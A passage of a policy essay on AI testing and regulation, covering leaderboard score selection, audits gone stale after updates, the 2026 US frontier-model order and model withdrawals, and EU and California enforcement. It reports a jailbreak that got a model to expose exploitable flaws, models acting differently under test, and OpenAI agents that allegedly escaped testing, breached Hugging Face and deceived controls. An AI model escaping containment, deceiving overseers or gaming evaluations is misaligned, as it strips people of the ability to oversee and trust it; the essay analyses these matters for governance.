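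Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about 3.7 times their official figure, and those registered in 2023 about five times. They attributed the gap mainly to an overestimate of the share of driving done on electric power. EU rules call for an adjustment in 2027, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) predicts that a revised calculation will narrow the gap. Carmakers could benefit from the error without deceiving anyone, and they had little reason to hurry its correction.

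AI test designers could make the same kind of mistake. They might use short questions in English, while customers leave the model to work alone for hours in several languages. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in practice.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. It provides detailed evidence of how AI developers behave when a score matters to them, though it isn't a safety test.

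*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had privately tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could publish only the score of its favourite version.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. They began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals, and then collected contests from the site to identify the private versions. The operator has disputed several of their conclusions but not the existence of private testing.

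Part of the advantage of testing many versions is luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above their true level.

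LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the advantage is smaller and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. It dismissed the researchers' simulation, saying they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. That criticism seems fair, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

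LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the advantage of picking the version that voters like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the leaderboard helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable only if voters' tastes match users' needs and users get the version that voters rated. When Meta's Maverick model reached second place, users were puzzled because they had found it worse than some lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one possible reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

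Training can also raise a score without making a model much better in general. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

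Selective reporting would do more damage in a safety test, where no stream of public votes corrects the result later. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 27 equally unsafe versions and each result is independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. With three versions, the chance of a lucky pass falls to 14%. Publication matters more, because readers who saw one pass and 26 failures would draw the right conclusion without any limit. LMArena made a weaker promise, to mark the published score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first replies had avoided the main point,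 the unpublished scores.

### Changes after the test

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March, when it can only answer questions and a filter blocks requests about weapons. In April the developer lets the model browse the web and run code. In May the developer loosens the filter, which had been blocking biology students' questions. The March certificate is still accurate for the version the auditor tested, but that version is no longer sold.

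Each of these changes may be sensible, and banning them would also stop developers from fixing faults. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse at the right time, which requires each certificate to name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. But they conceded that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review. Financial auditors have established ways to judge when an error is big enough to matter, but AI auditors have no equivalent for a model that has become slightly better at writing malicious code.

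### What a short test can miss

A tester with little time will probably miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who tries 3,000 random conversations has a 74% chance of seeing no failure at all. After 30,000 conversations, that chance falls to 5%. If customers hold a million conversations a day, about 100 will include the failure.

Expert testers do better because they look for weaknesses deliberately, but that also takes time. Brundage and colleagues expected even their most basic level of audit to take several weeks to a few months. The voluntary American scheme gives the government at most 30 days, and a developer can use up much of that by supplying the model late or answering questions slowly.

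Limited access causes a different problem, because testers who can only send questions to the finished product can't always tell why it refuses to answer. The model may not know how to make the weapon, or it may know and a filter may have blocked the answer. If it does know, an attacker who gets past the filter or steals the model could get the answer. To find out which is true, testers need a version without the safeguards, and for greater confidence they may also need to retrain it. Models may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

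### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions the developer hasn't seen | Experts must keep writing new ones | Questions can leak once testers use them |
| Sampling the version customers get | Regular testing by someone outside the company | Can't reach models that the company uses only internally |
| Retesting after specified changes | Repeated audits, and possibly delayed updates | Developers can describe a change as minor or split it up |
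| Comparing test results with incidents | A reporting system and staff to analyse the reports | Evidence arrives late, and the worst incidents are rare |

Secret questions help only if the developer hasn't seen them, and most testing takes place on the developer's own computers, where its staff may be able to read them. Brundage and colleagues want protected environments that prevent this. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tested such an environment, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. A simpler safeguard is a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or train on them, though an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to challenge a bad question.

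Sampling is probably the cheapest of the four. A tester could open an ordinary customer account every month, ask a few hundred questions and compare the answers with those from the certified version. The EU now requires national authorities to test cars already on the road. If they find deviations or "artificial strategies", they must report them and have the certificates corrected, according to the European Commission. In the Volkswagen case, the EPA's checks on cars in use found nothing, which shows that sampling also needs unfamiliar questions or conditions. Sampling would also have missed one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach, because that model had no customers.

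Retesting is the most direct way to deal with changes made after the test, but a full audit of every update would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000. Auditing monthly updates would therefore cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. A frontier developer could afford this, but qualified auditors are scarce, and each audit might still be running when the next update arrived. A better rule would require a short automated test for every update and a fuller review after listed changes, such as new tools or a weaker filter. To stop developers from splitting one large change into several small ones, testers should compare each update with the last fully audited version as well as with the previous update.

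Comparing test results with incidents is the only one of the four that can show whether the test was any good. The EU does something similar for cars. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance, and the latest data from the European Environment Agency cover 9.9 million cars and vans. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the first results, which showed that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their test values and diesel cars 18.1% more.

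A car burns fuel on every trip, but AI catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure their rate, so regulators would learn more from frequent, smaller failures. If a developer's filter stopped 95% of attacks in testing, regulators could compare that figure with the share of known attacks it stopped in use. The developer holds most of the records of those attacks, though, and it may overlook some failures and has little reason to search hard for them.

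Even good data won't close the gap between laboratory and road emissions unless regulators act on them. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess whether it could adjust carmakers' official emissions if the gap grows, so that a better laboratory result would count only if emissions on the road improved to match. Díaz and colleagues argue that the adjustment could begin in 2027. The current law envisages 2030, which is 23 years after the EU announced the limits.

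## Approving models before the criteria exist

Even a test that reflects real use can't settle whether a company may release a model. Someone also has to decide which result is good enough, and developers need to know that before they apply. The US has come closest to licensing frontier AI in June 2026, when the government controlled who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI without having published any such standard.

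### The order of 2 June

President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before it was due to take place on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) says that critics feared the order would block innovation, and that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so most of the rewriting may have happened before the public saw any text.

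Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and there is a good security argument for it. The newest models can find flaws that programmers have overlooked for years in software that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. Giving defenders such a model a few weeks before everyone else would let them fix the worst flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them. Anthropic had acted on the same reasoning in April, when it announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners before a wider release.

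The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, would set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

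Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from citing that section of the order as authority for a licence. They keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers within ten days.

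### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Commerce issued the export-control order described earlier only a few days after Claude Fable 5 became available. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. Anthropic cut off all users' access to both models on 12 June. According to the law firm Steptoe, the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw.

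That evidence is hard to interpret, because defenders also need to find flaws in code. Ten days earlier, Trump had told officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get AI tools for cyber defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. So the ability to find flaws could hardly be enough reason to withdraw a model. The case for withdrawal depended on how much more Fable 5 would help an attacker than the models already on sale.

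On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Slaughter and May note that restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. Commerce's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter for Fable 5. Anthropic also agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

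The filter and the search for flaws are sensible responses to a jailbreak. The promise about future launches has little to do with the jailbreak, since it concerns other models. It gave officials influence over releases that the June order had left to the developer. Anthropic chose to make the promise, but did so while its best models were off the market.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Around the same time, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe reports that the list was not public and that organisations could not apply to join it. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It doesn't object to government testing in general, and by August it was asking policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support.

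A limited release to defenders is a reasonable way to provide the head start described above, but the selection process was opaque. A hospital chain with old software couldn't find out whether it qualified or how to qualify, and a company whose competitor was on the list couldn't ask why. The law firm Cravath also raised the question of whether decisions depended on a few individuals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, although he didn't directly oversee AI testing.

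### Ball's charge of licensing without requirements

Dean Ball, whose plan for competing private certifiers came up earlier, had served for a time in the Trump administration. On 26 June he argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really set up an involuntary licensing regime, and that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He wrote that a major problem was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He thought even the administration didn't know which safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

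The Fable 5 episode partly fits the definition of a licence given earlier. The export-control order made it unlawful to serve foreign nationals, but Anthropic could presumably have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell them apart. GPT-5.6 fits less well, because Ball describes a government request, not a legal ban. But OpenAI received that request in the same month that Commerce's order had taken a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in the cybersecurity order, calling it "voluntary in form" while pointing to the classified benchmarks and the review window that the government would manage.

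Ball couldn't prove that officials lacked a standard, since they might have kept one private, but the dates support him. The order gave the agencies until 1 August to work out the threshold and the review process, so they were still supposed to be writing the criteria when they were restricting models in June.

Officials who find a new danger can't always wait for rules to be written, so a temporary emergency restriction is defensible without them. This is a good defence of the first days of the Fable 5 order, but a weaker one of a private list of approved customers, because officials who had time to choose 20 organisations also had time to write down their criteria.

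### A finished framework that stayed private

By late July the government was reportedly close to finishing the voluntary testing framework. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

A White House official confirmed to reporters that the administration had met its 1 August deadline but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

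Accounts differ on how much the companies knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details before a White House briefing on 4 August. The Croatian site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both could be true if the companies had read a draft but not the final version.

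The official also told Axios that the administration wouldn't publish something merely because it was unclassified. This weakens the security argument for secrecy. The benchmark is classified, and publishing its questions would show hostile states what American testers can detect. But if the rest of the framework is unclassified, the government has already judged that releasing it would not cause the harm to national security that classification is meant to prevent.

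In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had largely missed the preview. The White House doesn't seem to have published the framework since. In June, Ball had complained that nobody knew the requirements. After the August briefing, some large companies knew at least part of them, but most other people didn't.

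That is worse for competition, though better for the companies that were briefed. Semafor pointed out that a company without a briefing would have trouble deciding whether to take part. Open-source developers may need the criteria most, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't switch it off for three weeks while officials test a new filter.

### How approval becomes a negotiation

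A developer makes many decisions about safeguards months before it releases a model. If it knows that its filter must stop 95% of a certain kind of attack, it can design and test the filter while the model is still in training. If it learns this after applying for approval, it has a finished product that it can't sell until it rebuilds the filter. It may also spend money on the wrong safeguards, such as protection against biological misuse when officials care mostly about hacking.

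Without a published standard, a company also has no way to show that it has done enough. Suppose a hypothetical developer would earn $40 million a week from a new model, and an official asks it to clear its next launch with the government too, which the company thinks would cost it $100 million. If the model had met a public standard, the company could refuse. Without one, it has to guess how long refusing would prolong the restriction, and it will agree if it expects to lose more than two and a half weeks of sales. A smaller laboratory that faced the same $100 million cost but earned $4 million a week from an equally dangerous model would refuse unless it expected to lose more than 25 weeks. The concessions the government gets would therefore depend on how much money each company loses from delay, and very little on how dangerous its model is.

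The lack of published criteria also hurts officials, who have to explain a refusal to the company's investors, customers and friends in Congress. "It failed the published test" is a much stronger explanation than a private judgment. A secret standard is easy to relax. If the White House let a favoured company release a model that had done worse than Fable 5, outsiders would have no score or rule to cite against the decision. The government's critics also couldn't show that an unwelcome decision was unfair. Ball, who had worked for the same administration, couldn't tell whether the action on Fable 5 was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

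Companies with early access to officials can also shape the rules. Slaughter and May advise developers that voluntary standards may later become binding and that early engagement may let them influence how this happens, but add that taking part does not guarantee against government intervention. A developer can therefore cooperate fully and still suddenly lose its product, which reduces the incentive to cooperate. The September accord does not supply criteria for release either, since its signatories have until 31 January 2027 to put their own minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

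### The testing centre and the White House

Independent test results could limit this kind of bargaining, because both companies and the public could cite them. The small centre within the US Commerce Department that assesses AI models might provide them. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

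On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity. The White House didn't respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told AP that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. AP didn't report that anyone had changed a finding, but the risk is serious when the White House also chooses who may use a model. An official who wants a quick launch, or a further concession from the company, would have a reason to prefer one test result over another.

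If the president formally moved the centre, Congress could read the order and question the new boss, but an informal request may leave no document to examine.

The centre also lacks protections that might help its staff resist pressure. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

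### Approving drugs against a deadline

Even with published criteria, reviewers may make careless decisions if they have too little time to apply them. The FDA has long had written requirements for new medicines, but since 1992 it has also had deadlines. Drug companies agreed to pay fees for reviews, and in return the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent each year reviewing new drugs. The deadlines weren't legally binding, but Congress considered whether the FDA met them when it periodically renewed the agency's right to collect the fees.

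Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether deadline pressure affected safety. (Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, later doubted that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI.) They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label.

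| Version | Approved close to the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, approvals from 1993 to 2004 | 14% of 97 drugs had severe safety problems | 3% of 216 |
| Corrected, 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 |

The FDA immediately disputed the original figures, saying that its records of approval times differed from the researchers' and that it couldn't reproduce their results. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter and his colleagues had put only 31% in that group. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Managers were allowed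 to miss a deadline if they needed to.

Carpenter then published the corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted his team had left out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing many more. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from more than four to about three.

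The argument over approval dates mattered because these percentages are based on few drugs. The corrected rates represent about 13 troubled drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 among the others. If more accurate dates moved just four of the 13 into the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may collect near the deadline and turn out to be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to it. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could say whether two more months would have made a difference for any particular drug. The study is decent evidence that something went wrong more often near the deadline, but weaker evidence that the deadline was the cause. Deadlines also helped patients get useful drugs much sooner, as average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

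Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers. The system he criticised gave the FDA a strong financial reason to meet deadlines, because Congress could see at once when the agency missed one, whereas a side effect that reviewers overlooked might take years to appear.

The American AI scheme gives a much smaller testing body 30 days, a tenth of the FDA's standard period. An FDA reviewer who needs longer can miss the deadline and keep the drug off the market. Under the voluntary AI scheme, the developer can go ahead after 30 days unless officials find another way to stop it. If testing is unfinished by then, either the developer goes ahead as if the model had passed, or officials return to the kind of private pressure that OpenAI experienced.

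### What to publish before the first application

Separating the test questions from the rules for using the answers resolves much of the dispute about secrecy. The table shows this distinction for the American scheme as of summer 2026.

| What applicants need to know | What can stay secret | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need approval | The benchmark's questions | The NSA director sets the level through a classified process; developers can ask whether a model is covered |
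| What result counts as a pass | The attacks that testers will try | No public pass mark |
| Who decides, and who can overrule them | The names of individual testers | The order names nobody to decide on a release |
| How long the review takes, and what happens if it runs over | Nothing | Up to 30 days of government access; no limit on the stage with trusted partners |
| When officials may restrict or withdraw a model | Details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it | Commerce used export controls; no public standard for the next case |
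| How a company gets reasons and can appeal | Trade secrets and details useful for an attack | The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court |

The rule for reviews that miss their deadline needs the most care, because both simple options reward delay. If the model goes on sale automatically, a developer gains by answering testers' questions slowly. If it stays off the market, officials can block it by doing nothing. The clock should therefore start only when testers have full access, and pause whenever they are waiting for the developer. If the testers haven't finished after 30 days, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers who meet published conditions. After another 30 days, the agency would have to approve it for everyone or publish its reasons for refusing.

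The agency should also record how close to the deadline it made each decision and publish each model's later safety record. Researchers could then repeat Carpenter's comparison without first arguing about the dates. The agency's budget shouldn't depend on how quickly it makes decisions.

Officials could publish a provisional pass mark that expires after six months, even if they think the science is too young for a lasting one, and judge each model by the version in force on the day its developer applied. Some of the provisional thresholds would prove wrong. But a developer that thought one was too strict, or a security researcher who thought it too lax, could say so before the next model arrived, which nobody outside the government could do in June.

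## Enforcing the rules once they apply

A published standard changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects someone to notice a breach and act on it. The frontier AI rules are too new to show whether regulators will do that. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, so it has had longer to enforce its rule.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine violators up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

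Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check whether 391 employers were following the law. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The study couldn't show that any of the other 373 employers were breaking the law by not posting an audit.

The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, uses it too lightly to be covered, or is breaking the law.

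Suppose a company gets 600 applications for a job, its software scores them, and a recruiter reads the top 40. The company's written policy gives the score the same weight as experience and education, so its lawyer concludes that the law doesn't apply. In practice, the score alone ruled out the other 560 applicants, because nobody read their applications. The city could make a good case that the company was covered, but only if it learned how the recruiter worked. The lawyer may believe the advice is correct, so the company can avoid the duty without lying or hiding anything.

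This discretion may also bias which audits get published. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its software and published nothing.

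A published audit can also mean different things at different companies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city largely let auditors decide how to access the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers could leave certain historical data out of the audit if they disclosed the omission.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city was enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that his team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The comptroller's team would have had the same difficulty as the students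 in proving that any of these cases was a breach.

The department struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to reveal these employers, whom a regulator most needs to find, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and limited proactive enforcement among the failings. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

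Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. They apply to a few well-known companies and use measurable thresholds for computing and revenue, so a developer has less room to argue that it isn't covered. But developers still make similar judgements about individual duties, such as whether an accident is serious enough to report.

### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their models' attacks on other companies. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

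In late August the Commission's AI Office sent two sets of formal requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Commissioner Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

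Anyone can see that a training summary is missing, but here too the gap doesn't prove a breach, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a model's type and release date affect which duties apply, so the developer's name isn't enough to identify them. Unlike the students in New York, the Commission can demand an explanation from a company that has published nothing.

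The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and what each company had changed in response, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The companies may have a partial legal defense, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those a developer is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

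The official's distinction is sensible as policy, because a hospital whose records an AI agent has stolen is harmed whether or not the agent was on sale. It is weaker as a reading of the law. OpenAI had not offered the escaped unreleased model to anyone, and breaking into a company's servers hardly counts as placing a product on the market. The Commission has an easier argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI had begun to release.

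### From a request to a fine

An early step is a request for information, which must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model and require the developer to give it access. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

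Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A false answer or a refusal to give access can itself lead to a fine, so the Commission doesn't have to complete every step in order.

In late November the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission used the later steps where necessary. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. For example, the heavier duties generally start at 10²⁵ training operations, and the developer calculates that total itself and notifies the Commission. Under the Code of Practice, the developer also proposes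 how much risk is acceptable.

The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results for itself. That is a fair demand, since asking a company for more information mostly produces more declarations. Fines for lying deter a company only if it thinks it might be caught. Evaluating a model directly would give the Commission evidence that hadn't passed through the developer. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and it is normal to ask questions before inspecting. It would be more worrying if the Commission still hadn't evaluated a model after receiving several unsatisfactory answers.

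### Incident reports in California

Outsiders can't yet count the incident reports that developers have filed under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027.

Even a complete count would reveal little about how often developers lose control of their models, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. As enacted, it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

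The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injuries. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the first definition didn't apply, which left the question of whether its agents' deception was dangerous enough to meet the second. OpenAI has the best evidence on that question and would also be the first to answer it. Like an employer under Local Law 144, a developer can sincerely decide that it has nothing to report, and the state receives no record of that decision.

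Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A wider definition of these incidents would help, but a small office would also have to sort through many minor reports.

### The case against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under SB 53. In 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His office formally began investigating the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information around the end of that month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said his office was trying to determine whether developers had failed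 in their responsibilities, so he was not yet accusing OpenAI of having done so.

He did accuse it on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the breach OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out. It allegedly learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

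OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But neither of the suit's two claims is brought under SB 53. One uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community.

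Bonta's choice to rely on older laws doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53. Those laws suit his aims better in some respects. SB 53 provides for fines, but he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The older laws also let him avoid arguing about whether the breach fits SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. However, a victory might leave the main questions about SB 53 unanswered, such as how precisely a developer has to follow its own framework.

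The fines Bonta requests are modest, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million, but only if the state proved that each incident broke that law.

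Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent taking harmless but unauthorised actions. Bonta's office says it can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

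The table sorts these cases by how far each has gone. In an inquiry, an authority asks questions. In an allegation, someone claims that a company broke the law. In a finding, a body with the authority to decide has reached a conclusion.

| Action | Status in early December 2026 | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller's review of Local Law 144 | Finding, about the city's enforcement | Whether any of the employers broke the law |
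| Commission's August requests | Inquiry | Whether the recipients have complied with the AI Act |
| Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and whether either company broke it |
| California's subpoena | Inquiry | Whether OpenAI has answered fully |
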